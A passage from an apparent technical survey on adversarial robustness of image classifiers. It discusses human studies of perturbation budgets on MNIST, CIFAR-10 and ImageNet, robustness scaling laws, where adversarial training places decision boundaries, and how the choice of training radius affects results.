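Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two errors. In a sensitivity error, a small change to an image changes the network's prediction, although people still see the same class. In an invariance error, the change makes people see a different class, but the network's prediction stays the same. They argue that training on balls of a fixed size cannot prevent both.

Their ImageNet example is a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is an l2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. Slightly stronger noise would presumably leave it recognisable too, so some goldfinch pictures lie further from the original than the pineapple does. That leaves two options for the training radius:

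- If the radius is below 19, the noisier goldfinch lies outside the ball, and the network may get it wrong.
- If the radius is above 19, the pineapple lies inside the ball, and training teaches the network to call it a goldfinch.

A distance measure would avoid this problem if every picture of the original's class were closer to the original than any picture of another class. Park and colleagues' alignment condition is much the same. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task. With the measure, one could label any picture correctly by comparing it with one example of each class. Conversely, one could build the measure from a perfect classifier by setting the distance to 0 for two pictures of the same class and 1 otherwise.

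The argument applies to the training objective and doesn't show that every classifier must make one of the errors. A network trained with a small radius may still recognise the noisier goldfinch, as people do.

A second, artificial example shows how a network can make many invariance errors and still get excellent scores. Each input has two features. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. The second is +1 or −1 and matches the class in 99% of the dataset, but outside the dataset it matches little better than chance. A classifier that uses only the second feature has a robust accuracy of 99% at an l∞ budget of 0.99, because the attacker can't reverse that feature's sign. But any change above 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first feature, and with it the true class, while the classifier's answer stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright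 pixels in MNIST images is like the second feature. Although it doesn't define an 8, it helps to identify one in the dataset and survives changes of 0.4.

### Attacked photographs at 8/255

MNIST is unusual because its budget is nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran the main human study at 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They also trained the CIFAR-10 network that tops the RobustBench table, with 73.71% robust accuracy. AutoAttack made this network fail on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

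On average, human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of its four raters, or one confident rater, gave it the original label. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network. Only these "deceptive" images, about 2.8% of the test set, clearly show another class, while the rest of the invalid images don't clearly show any class.

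Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy under attack at 90.46%, assuming that people would classify 7,371 of the images correctly. They conclude that nobody can reach 100% on this benchmark. But people also misclassified about 11% of the unattacked versions of the other 2,629 images, which accounts for about 3 of the 9.5 percentage points lost. Those 2,629 images are harder than average because they include the roughly 632 that the network gets wrong even without an attack.

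The study may also have missed some label changes. It covered only attacked images that fooled the network, so it couldn't find invariance errors like those on MNIST, where people label the changed image differently but the network's prediction stays the same. Three raters, all from the team that built the network, are also too few for a precise estimate.

Even so, invalid images explain only part of the network's failure. Removing them raises its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Of the 26 points it lost on the full test set, about 7 came from invalid images and 19 from images in which raters could still identify the right class.

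*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives a smaller example. A lecture audience chose classes from a short list for two images that an attack had changed by at most 8/255. Most classified a house as a road and the sea as a mountain, as the network had. Fort argues that benchmarks may be wrong to count such cases as failures, but two images are too few to show how common they are. Estimates of the self-ensemble defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 range from 14% in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) to a little over 20% in Fort's own test. If invalid images are about as common there as on CIFAR-10, they account for only a small part of the defence's failures.

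### A scaling law that levels off at 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted how far robust accuracy could rise with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated CIFAR-10-style images, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48,

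where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as N and D grow, which leaves a loss of 0.48. The researchers convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their networks:

robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, almost the same as the human estimate. With the best image generators they had, the remaining loss is about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used.

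The match with the human figure is weak evidence that both have the same cause. The researchers also fitted a second formula, whose remaining loss of 0.52 gives a ceiling of about 87%. The constant in each formula includes any loss that more parameters and data don't remove, such as loss from weaknesses of the training method, and all the networks had the same basic design. Yang and colleagues showed, by training on the test images, that a network can represent a classifier that scores above 90%. The law predicts what one training method would achieve on new images if the trend continued.

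### Larger budgets

The evidence for larger CIFAR-10 budgets is weaker. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021) looked at attacked examples in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* and judged that the changes are barely detectable at 16/255 and that the class is hard to recognise at 30/255. They were choosing an upper limit for their own tests and did not ask independent raters.

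Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran user studies with 399 participants and images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. One group labelled original images, another labelled images changed to fool only networks, and a third labelled images changed to fool people as well. The third group often put its images in a different class from the originals, although the changes were within limits that earlier papers had used. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the l∞ changes that reliably misled people on CIFAR-10 had a size of 25/255.

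A budget of 25/255 is just below 27/255, half the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 classes. The existence theorem therefore still guarantees a classifier that keeps the original label on every stored image under any perturbation within this budget, although people can no longer be relied on to see the original class.

Whether a perturbation changes what an image shows depends on the network it was made against as well as its size. Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, altered a picture of a bird so that networks would classify it as a ship. As the budget grew, the images altered against an adversarially trained network gradually came to look like a ship, while those altered against an ordinary network still looked like a bird covered in noise.

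*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) measured this effect on people. The 119 participants saw Restricted ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels for 0.2 seconds and chose among nine classes. With an l2 budget of 30, attacks on a robust network led people to choose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack was designed to produce a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network had almost no effect. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

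An l2 budget of 30 is ten times the customary ImageNet budget, so the study doesn't suggest that perturbations within the customary budget can change what people see. Spread evenly, a perturbation of size 30 changes each color channel of each pixel by about 20/255. It is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, which Gaziv and colleagues put at about 130. They also tried blending each picture with a real image of the target class, but within the same budget this had no effect on what people saw. A perturbation can therefore change what people see while being smaller than a blend toward another stored image would need to be. The separation test measures only the straight-line distance between stored images, so it misses these smaller perturbations.

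Anyone checking a budget should show people adversarial images made against the most robust network available, because attacks on an ordinary network look like noise and would make the budget seem safer than it is.

Ordinary networks make a similar mistake at extreme distances. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 images by an l2 distance of about 16 while keeping the attacked network's answer correct. That network remained almost fully confident, but a second network recognised only 49% of the images, and five people in a pilot also did worse than the attacked network. Adversarial training did not prevent this. The distance is 32 times the usual l2 budget, so the result is weak evidence about that budget, but it shows that a network's answer can stay the same when changes make an image hard to recognise.

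### Disagreement between robust networks and people

Attacks on robust networks can change what people see, which suggests that these networks might draw their boundaries roughly where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet networks trained at 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two networks would confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes.

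Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network, while the majority answer of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. The networks' average had to be close to 50%, because every human answer matches one of the two networks and contradicts the other. The differences between the networks' scores are more informative, and none of the four did clearly better than the rest.

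A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, their labels matched a participant's 67.3% of the time, while labels from two participants matched 81.3% of the time. This shows that robust networks often label unusual images differently from people, even when people label those images fairly consistently. It doesn't measure label changes within a budget, because the pictures are not small perturbations of photographs.

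### Original labels and human labels

When robust accuracy is measured, an answer counts as correct if it matches the original label, so a perfect score on separated images is still possible in principle, whatever people see in the altered pictures.

Let s be the share of test images that an attacker can alter, within the budget, so that people would put them in another class. A classifier that always agrees with people will change its label for those images too, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − s. A classifier with 100% robust accuracy must disagree with people about at least one altered version of each of those images.

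On MNIST at 0.3, s is about a fifth or more, so a classifier that always agreed with people could score at most about 80%. The network with 92% robust accuracy therefore gets part of its score by giving labels that people would disagree with. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the deceptive images suggest that s is at least 2 or 3%. No current network is close enough to 97% for this to limit its score, but a future score of 99% would be reason to suspect that the network disagrees with people on some images.

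The right label depends on the system's purpose. If the system has to identify what was in front of the camera, it should still label a photograph of a dog "dog" after someone tampers with it. If it has to predict what viewers will see, its label should match the altered picture.

The classifier receives only the picture, however, and can't distinguish an altered 1 from a genuine 7 with a faint bar. This hardly matters on MNIST, because the digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might contain none of their altered digits. But a bank's cheque reader will sometimes receive a real 7 with a faint bar, and a network trained to ignore every change of up to 0.3 may classify it as a 1 even without an attack. Some of the bank's 1s and 7s may also be less than 0.6 apart, which would make a perfect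 robust score impossible even when scored against the original labels.

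## Finding where adversarial training places the boundary

Adversarial training specifies the correct label only inside a ball around each training image. On a well-separated dataset, most of the space between the classes lies outside these balls, and the decision boundary has to pass through that space. Judging whether the boundary is in the right place first requires a criterion for where it should be.

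### Three meanings of a proper boundary

- A midway boundary is equally far from the nearest possible images of two classes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, call it the decision axis. No other boundary keeps a larger minimum distance from the images.
- A Bayes-optimal boundary gives every point its most probable class, which makes the fewest errors on unaltered images.
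- A human boundary runs where people change their answer.

Suppose cat images are spread along a line in a bell curve centred at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and equally many dog images in one centred at 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point halfway between the averages is 0.50, but the Bayes-optimal boundary is at 0.44, where the curves cross, because the dogs are more spread out. Now suppose instead that no cat lies above 0.40 and no dog below 0.50. When classes have a gap like this between them, Bayes-optimality doesn't single out one boundary. The middle of the gap is at 0.45, but every boundary between 0.40 and 0.50 is Bayes-optimal because no image falls there.

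The midway boundary depends on the norm. For Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the l2 midway boundary is 0.15 from each sphere. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell find a point on the l∞ midway boundary by resting a cube on top of the inner sphere and enlarging it until its corners touch the outer one. The cube's centre is then equally far from both spheres in l∞. For these radii, it is only 0.033 from the inner sphere in l2, so a boundary that is ideal against l∞ attacks can be weak against l2 attacks.

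They use this result to explain why Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against l∞ attacks, does badly against l2 attacks. Other researchers had called this overfitting to the l∞ norm. The explanation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the network's boundary is near the l∞ midway boundary.

Trained networks also often place their boundaries where a person would not. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) looked at images lying exactly on the decision boundaries of networks for MNIST, traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Many of these images clearly belonged to one class, even when the network was adversarially trained.

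### Boundaries with the same training score

The simplest score for adversarial training is the adversarial 0-1 loss, which is the robust error on the training images. When the classes are more than 2ε apart, this loss is zero for every boundary that separates them and stays outside the ε-balls around the training images. Such a boundary can run midway between the classes or just outside the balls of one class.

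The closest differently labelled pair of CIFAR-10 training images is 0.212 apart in l∞, and the usual training radius is 0.031. On the straight line between the two images, the balls of that radius around them take up the first 0.031 and the last 0.031. The boundary can cross anywhere in the middle 0.150, which is about 71% of the gap. A crossing at 0.035 has the same loss as one at the midpoint, 0.106, although it is only a third as far from the first image.

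The same calculation for the other measured datasets gives:

| Dataset | Smallest gap (l∞) | Training radius | Free part of the gap | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.3 | 0.137 | 19% |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 0.537 | 73% |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.032 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 0.150 | 71% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 0.170 | 94% |

These shares are for the closest pair in each dataset, so the free share is larger for most images. The average CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour in another class, and 87% of that distance is free.

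A one-dimensional example also leaves out most of the problem, because with more dimensions a boundary can come close to an image from directions other than the one towards the other image. In an example with two-channel images, a cat is at (0.3, 0.5), a dog is at (0.7, 0.5) and the l∞ training radius is 0.1, so the balls are squares with sides of 0.2. One possible boundary is the vertical line halfway between the images, which is 0.2 from both. Another is a square with sides of 0.22 centred on the cat, with everything outside it labelled "dog". Both boundaries have zero adversarial loss.

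With the square boundary, an attacker can get the cat labelled "dog" by raising the second channel from 0.5 to just over 0.61. The second channel is 0.5 in both images, so it doesn't distinguish the cat from the dog. The altered cat is still 0.4 from the dog. The training images contain no example that would make this label wrong.

Photographs leave a great many such directions empty. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested the effect of empty directions by placing two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 3, in spaces with more and more dimensions. Ordinarily trained networks became steadily easier to attack as the number of dimensions grew, although the circles stayed the same distance apart and they sampled both densely.

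### How little of the surrounding space the balls cover

A classifier has to resist attacks on every possible image, including those outside the training set. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model the possible images of a class as a manifold, a smooth surface with k dimensions inside a space with d dimensions. A robust classifier must be right in the whole "tube" of points within ε of that surface, while adversarial training covers only balls around n samples from it. In l2, and as long as ε is small compared with the bends in the surface, they prove that the share of the tube inside the balls is at most

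π^(k/2) × Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) × n × ε^k / V,

where V is the k-dimensional volume of the surface and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

If training images form a square grid on a flat two-dimensional sheet in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, and the grid is just fine enough for every point on the sheet to lie within ε of an image, the balls around the images cover the whole sheet. By the formula, however, the balls fill at most π/3,072 of the tube, or about 0.1%. For a ten-dimensional sheet with the same kind of grid, the limit is about four parts in a trillion.

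These figures make the problem look worse than it is. In so many dimensions, nearly all of the tube lies close to its outer edge, so the points that the balls miss are often only just outside them. On the flat sheets in this example, no point of the tube is more than √2 × ε from a training image. A network would therefore be robust on the whole sheet if it stayed correct just beyond the balls, up to 41% further out than its training radius.

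Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also consider a learner that guarantees the right label only inside the balls around the training images. The balls are as large as possible, with a radius of half the gap between the classes. They prove that if the classes are two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, this learner may still need 2^(k/2) times as many training images as a nearest-neighbour classifier to guarantee the same robustness. For 20-dimensional sheets, that is about a thousand times. This is a worst case, since a real network doesn't label points outside the balls arbitrarily.

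Their experiment with a real network was only partly reassuring. They trained it on two parallel two-dimensional sheets 2 apart, with an l2 training radius of 1. Balls around the 450 training points covered both sheets. Attacks smaller than 1 still succeeded on test points halfway between the training points, and they became easier as the researchers added empty dimensions. Denser samples of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier did better with 450. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) repeats the coverage theorem and also concludes that adversarial examples will be easy to find if a model behaves arbitrarily outside the balls.

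### What training favours inside the gap

The 0-1 loss changes in jumps and gives no direction for improvement, so networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss instead. For two classes, this loss is log(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero.

On the line through the closest CIFAR-10 pair, the facing edges of the two balls are at 0.031 and 0.181. If the score changes by w = 100 per unit of distance and the boundary is at the midpoint, the worst point in each ball has a margin of 7.5 and a loss of about 0.0006. Moving the boundary to 0.041 reduces the worst margin in the first ball to 1 and raises the loss there to 0.31, so the worst-case loss is much lower with the boundary at the midpoint.

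But the preference fades as the scores get steeper. With w = 1,000, the boundary at 0.041 has a worst margin of 10 and a loss of only 0.00005. A deep network can also make its score change steeply in one place and gently in another, so it can bring the loss close to zero with the boundary almost anywhere in the gap.

The outcome then depends on implicit bias, a training method's tendency to reach some equally good solutions rather than others. For a linear classifier on separable data, gradient descent on this loss slowly turns the boundary towards the straight one with the largest l2 margin. That boundary is midway between the classes, but only in l2 distance. Nobody has proved that training puts a deep network's boundary midway between images.

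Ordinary training, by contrast, seems to bring the boundary closer to the images over time. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the average distance from images to the decision boundary while networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then shrank, even while test error was still falling. On Fashion-MNIST, replacing half of each training batch with PGD images greatly reduced the shrinkage. The networks had the same architecture in both cases, so a lack of capacity can't explain why the boundary moved closer under ordinary training.

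Architecture also makes a difference. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimated how much surface a boundary has near the data. Among convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), those with less boundary surface were more accurate. The pattern was less consistent in fully connected networks. None of the networks were adversarially trained, and a boundary with little surface near the data isn't necessarily far from the images.

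A boundary close to the middle may also need a larger network. The boundary of a network with ReLU activation consists of flat pieces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculate how many straight segments are needed to separate two concentric circles. For radii 1 and 3, three segments are enough without an attacker. With an l2 budget of 0.9 the boundary needs at least 8, and with 0.99 at least 23, because it has to fit into a thinner ring around the midway circle. The number grows without limit as the budget approaches 1, half the gap between the circles.

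### A preference for short boundaries

When classes meet instead of leaving a gap, adversarial training does favour some boundaries over others. For two classes,

error under attack = clean error + ε × P,

where ε × P is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its boundary. Bungert and Stinson (2022), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, study P as ε shrinks to zero. If the density of images varies continuously, P approaches the length of the boundary (its surface area in higher dimensions), with each part weighted by the density of images there. They conclude that, as ε goes to zero, adversarial training approaches the Bayes-optimal classifier with the smallest weighted perimeter.

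Suppose images are spread evenly over a 1-by-1 square, and in a wide band across the middle each image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Every boundary that crosses the square within that band has the same clean error. If an attack can move each image by up to 0.01, a straight boundary of length 1 adds about 1% to the error under attack. A zigzag that climbs and falls at 45 degrees is 1.41 times as long and adds about 1.4%, so adversarial training should favor the straight boundary.

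Bungert and Stinson assume that the density of images is above zero everywhere, which rules out an empty gap. If there is a gap wider than 2ε, P is zero for every boundary outside the balls, however long or crooked it is.

If length through empty space counted too, a preference for short boundaries still wouldn't put them in the middle of a gap. In the example with one cat and one dog, the vertical line halfway between them has a length of 1, while the tight square around the cat has a perimeter of 0.88. The shorter boundary is therefore less robust.

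### How far the boundary moves when classes meet

In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved how far the best classifier under attack can be from the Bayes-optimal one. They compare the regions that the two classifiers assign to the same class, and take the largest distance from a point in either region to the other region. Within any bounded part of the space, this distance is at most

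- C × √ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary can have corners
- C × ε if it is smooth

where C is a constant that depends on the data and the norm.

In the bell-curve example, which is the smooth case, cats and dogs are equally common at the Bayes-optimal boundary, 0.44. But the cats are packed more tightly, so an attacker with a budget of 0.05 can push more cats than dogs across it. The best boundary under this attack is 0.461, a shift of about 0.019. Halving the budget to 0.025 halves the shift.

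The exponents in this result don't depend on the number of channels, d, which is a large improvement on an earlier bound by Morris and Murray that was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)). For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 that factor is 0.999, so the earlier bound hardly shrinks as the budget falls. The new constant C can still grow with d, and in the smooth case it is typically proportional to d. The theorem therefore gives a rate for small budgets but no usable distance for CIFAR-10.

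Morris and colleagues' result also doesn't apply to classes with a gap between them. It requires a density above zero everywhere and, near the Bayes-optimal boundary, a difference between the two class densities that grows at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. Both conditions fail inside a gap because both densities are zero there.

The conclusion also fails, because there is no single Bayes-optimal boundary to approach. At a radius of 0.031, two boundaries with zero adversarial loss can be 0.150 apart on the line between the closest CIFAR-10 images. With a smaller radius, they can be further apart.

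Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite samples, under stricter conditions. Both classes must have a density above some fixed level throughout the region, so any possible image could belong to either. The proof also requires at least about ε^(−Cd) samples, with C between 1.5 and 3. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, that number has more than 6,900 digits.

### Measured distances to the boundary

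Since theory doesn't settle where a real network's boundary lies, researchers have measured it. In the most detailed study, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (November 2026) used 100 CIFAR-10 test images that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest l2 change that crosses the boundary, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions.

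The table shows the accuracy of two copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, at each perturbation length. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training with an l2 radius of 0.5.

| l2 length | Ordinary, closest direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
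| 0.25 | 1.9% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Among correctly classified images, the median boundary distance is a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. The search can miss a shorter route, so the true distances may be smaller.

The smallest l2 distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes is 2.83, so a boundary midway between the closest pair would be 1.41 from each image. About 60% of the correctly classified images are within 1 of the adversarially trained network's boundary. Cat images are on average 9.93 from their nearest neighbour in another class, so a midway boundary would be about 5 away from a typical cat, but about 97% of the correctly classified images are within 2 of the network's boundary. Unseen images may make the true gap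 between classes narrower, but adversarial training has clearly not moved the boundary to the middle of the measured gap.

On MNIST, the boundary is further out. At an l2 length of 2, Paiton and colleagues' adversarially trained network was still 69.0% accurate, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary one. Most test digits are therefore further from the boundary than 1.20, which is half the smallest l2 gap on MNIST. At a length of 4, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 0.6%.

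For l∞, the robust accuracies on RobustBench partly show where the boundary lies. Half the smallest gap between classes in CIFAR-10 is 27/255. The best network on the leaderboard fails on about 26% of test images at 8/255, so it either misclassifies those images without any perturbation or has a boundary less than a third of 27/255 away from them.

Some older measurements of boundary distance are unreliable because they come from DeepFool, a fast attack that can greatly overestimate the distance. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. Mickisch and colleagues used it when they found that adversarial training nearly doubled the average l2 boundary distance on MNIST. Croce and colleagues compared DeepFool with a slower attack designed for ReLU networks, whose boundaries are made of flat pieces. The slower attack finds the closest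 boundary point on one piece and then searches nearby pieces. With an l2 budget of 2, an MNIST network adversarially trained against l∞ attacks kept 91.8% accuracy under DeepFool but only 3.2% under the slower attack.

Garaev, Rasheed and Khan also used DeepFool in *Not So Robust After All* (2023), and reported an average l∞ boundary distance of 0.303 for a CIFAR-10 network trained in l∞. That would be almost three times half the class gap. But in their tests, an l∞ attack of size 0.25 reduced the same network's accuracy to 5.2%, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average. For a smaller network, they found a shorter distance after l∞ training than after ordinary training, although the l∞-trained network resisted attacks much better. They question whether the method is reliable.

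### The shape of the boundary

A network could produce the distances in Paiton and colleagues' table with a boundary that forms a tight shell around each image, like the square around the cat, or with a flatter one. Curvature helps to distinguish the two. In the study's convention, curvature is positive if the boundary bends towards the image on either side of the measured point, as a shell would, and negative if it bends away.

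Paiton and colleagues found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter near attacked images and between pairs of test images, which is evidence against a tight shell in most directions. Curvature was more extreme in the directions the attack found than in random ones, so a boundary that is flat on average can still bend sharply in the directions an attacker would use.

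For about 81% of the correctly classified images, the adversarially trained network's boundary was also within a distance of 2 in at least ten mutually perpendicular directions. A single flat surface can't produce this, since moving parallel to it never reaches it. The boundary must bend or have several pieces near each of these images, which is possible with nine other classes.

Adversarial training also did not clearly bring the boundary closer to the human one. In ResNet-50, it made the mix of neighbouring classes more even for eight of the ten classes, although one might expect it to leave cats next to dogs and trucks next to cars. In a larger network, the mix became more even for only six classes, so the effect may be weak.

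The altered images didn't become ambiguous at any fixed distance either. Paiton and colleagues show a ship that could pass for a car at first glance after an l2 change of 1.12, and a horse that is still clearly a horse after a change of 1.2.

### Robustness beyond the training radius

On CIFAR-10, robustness declines gradually as the attack budget grows past the training radius. It would collapse there if boundaries always ran just outside the balls. Paiton and colleagues' network, trained with a radius of 0.5, still resisted attacks of twice that size on 40% of the images it classified correctly. Croce and colleagues trained a smaller network with an l2 radius of 80/255, or about 0.31. Its accuracy was 81% on clean images, and under attack it was 48% at a budget of 0.5, 20% at 1.0 and 11% at 1.25, about four times the training radius.

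Robustness on CIFAR-10 also carried over between norms. Croce and colleagues trained another copy in l∞ with a radius of 4/255, and its l2 results were almost the same, with 48% accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and 23% at 1.0. An l2 attack of these sizes can change some channels by far more than 4/255, so the network must have correctly classified many points outside its training balls.

The evidence from MNIST is less encouraging. Croce and colleagues' network, trained with an l2 radius of 2, had an accuracy of 67% at that attack budget, 37% at 2.5 and 10% at 3. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell attacked Mądry and colleagues' network, trained with an l∞ radius of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped to 0% at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every digit uniform grey, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearest neighbour kept an accuracy of 78% on the same altered images, but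 they were designed to fool the network, and a separate attack designed for nearest neighbour did fool it.

Changing the norm is a better test on MNIST, because an l2 attack of size 2 can't erase a digit. At that budget, the best attacks left the network trained in l2 with 67% accuracy, the one trained in l∞ with 3.2%, and an ordinary one with 0.2%. An l2 change of 2 spread evenly over 16 pixels alters each by 0.5, well outside an l∞ ball of 0.3. In directions like these, where a few pixels change a lot, the boundary of the network trained in l∞ seems to be only a little further away than an ordinary network's.

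## Choosing the perturbation size for training

Adversarial training doesn't constrain the decision boundary outside its perturbation balls, so one remedy is to make the balls larger. The distance between classes limits their size, but on CIFAR-10, training has problems well below that limit.

### The ceiling set by separation

If every image has the same training radius, the balls around images of different classes begin to meet when that radius reaches half the separation between classes. This limits the l∞ radius to 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. The SVHN limit is only one and a half times the usual radius.

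A perturbation size slightly above the ceiling does little harm, because only the closest pair of images from different classes conflicts. Conflicts can still occur below the ceiling, because the shifted and mirrored copies used in training may lie closer together than the original images.

Even a radius at the ceiling of 0.106 would leave most of the boundary unconstrained. The average CIFAR-10 training image is 0.479 from its nearest neighbour in another class. Balls of radius 0.106 around the two images cover 0.212 of that distance, which leaves 56% of it outside both balls.

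Separate radii for each image allow much more. Let dᵢ be the distance from image i to the nearest image of another class, and give image i a radius of dᵢ/2. For two images i and j of different classes, neither dᵢ nor dⱼ can be larger than the distance between them, so

dᵢ/2 + dⱼ/2 ≤ distance(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and the balls can touch but never overlap. On CIFAR-10 the average radius would be about 61/255. Attacks of 25/255 can already mislead people, so for a typical image human recognition sets a lower limit than separation does.

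### Results at larger radii

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks at three fixed l∞ radii, and another with a radius that grew steadily from 0 to 24/255 over 50 passes through the data. They attacked each test image with 320 runs of PGD, many of them aimed at other networks. The table shows accuracy on clean images and at three attack budgets.

| Training radius | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
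|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |

Doubling the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. It raised accuracy against attacks of 16/255 by ten points but did not improve accuracy against attacks of 8/255. At a fixed radius of 24/255, the network did about as well as guessing. No balls around stored images overlap at that radius, so a robust classifier for those images exists, but training failed to find it. Increasing the radius gradually prevented the collapse, though clean accuracy was still low.

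*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared radii of 8/255 and 16/255 for four training methods. With Mądry and colleagues' method, the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 81.1% to 64.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 48.6% to 46.2%. With TRADES, the larger radius lowered accuracy even under a strong gradient-based attack at 16/255, from 19.3% to 10.1%.

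Addepalli and colleagues blame conflicting labels. In their example, an attack of 16/255 makes a frog look partly like a deer, but the training label is still "frog". One of their experiments suggests that this is only part of the explanation. They trained one network at a fixed 16/255 and another with a radius that rose to 16/255, keeping the original labels for both. The network trained with the rising radius had a clean accuracy of 77.2%, compared with 71.6% for the other, and was also more accurate against attacks of 8/255. Label conflicts can't easily account for that difference, since both networks ended up training on the same size of attack.

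### Why a large radius can leave the boundary close

Ding and colleagues explain the failure by comparing the training radius with an image's current distance from the boundary. Training lowers the loss at the point within that radius where it is highest. If the boundary lies exactly at the training radius, this pushes it outwards. If the boundary lies further away, training raises a lower limit on its distance, which is still useful. But if the boundary is already inside the radius, training raises only an upper limit on its distance, and the boundary may not move.

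For example, suppose an image is 3/255 from the decision boundary and the training radius is 24/255. At the edge of the ball, a wrong class scores 10 higher than the right one. A training step that cuts this gap to 8 lowers the loss, but it could also move the boundary closer to the image, from 3/255 to 2/255. This also explains why gradually increasing the radius during training helps, since the ball starts out smaller than most images' distances to the boundary.

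They checked the prediction on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, using an l2 radius of 2.5. Some boundary distances grew beyond 2.5, but at the end of training 37.8% were still below 0.05, counting the distance for misclassified images as zero. The radius is above the l2 ceiling of 1.41, so a few balls overlap. But Dai and colleagues found that the unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 is still about zero at a budget of 2, so overlap probably explains very little of the 37.8%.

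### A different radius for each image

Ding and colleagues' own method, max-margin adversarial training (MMA), adjusts the radius to each image's boundary distance. Its objective is to minimise

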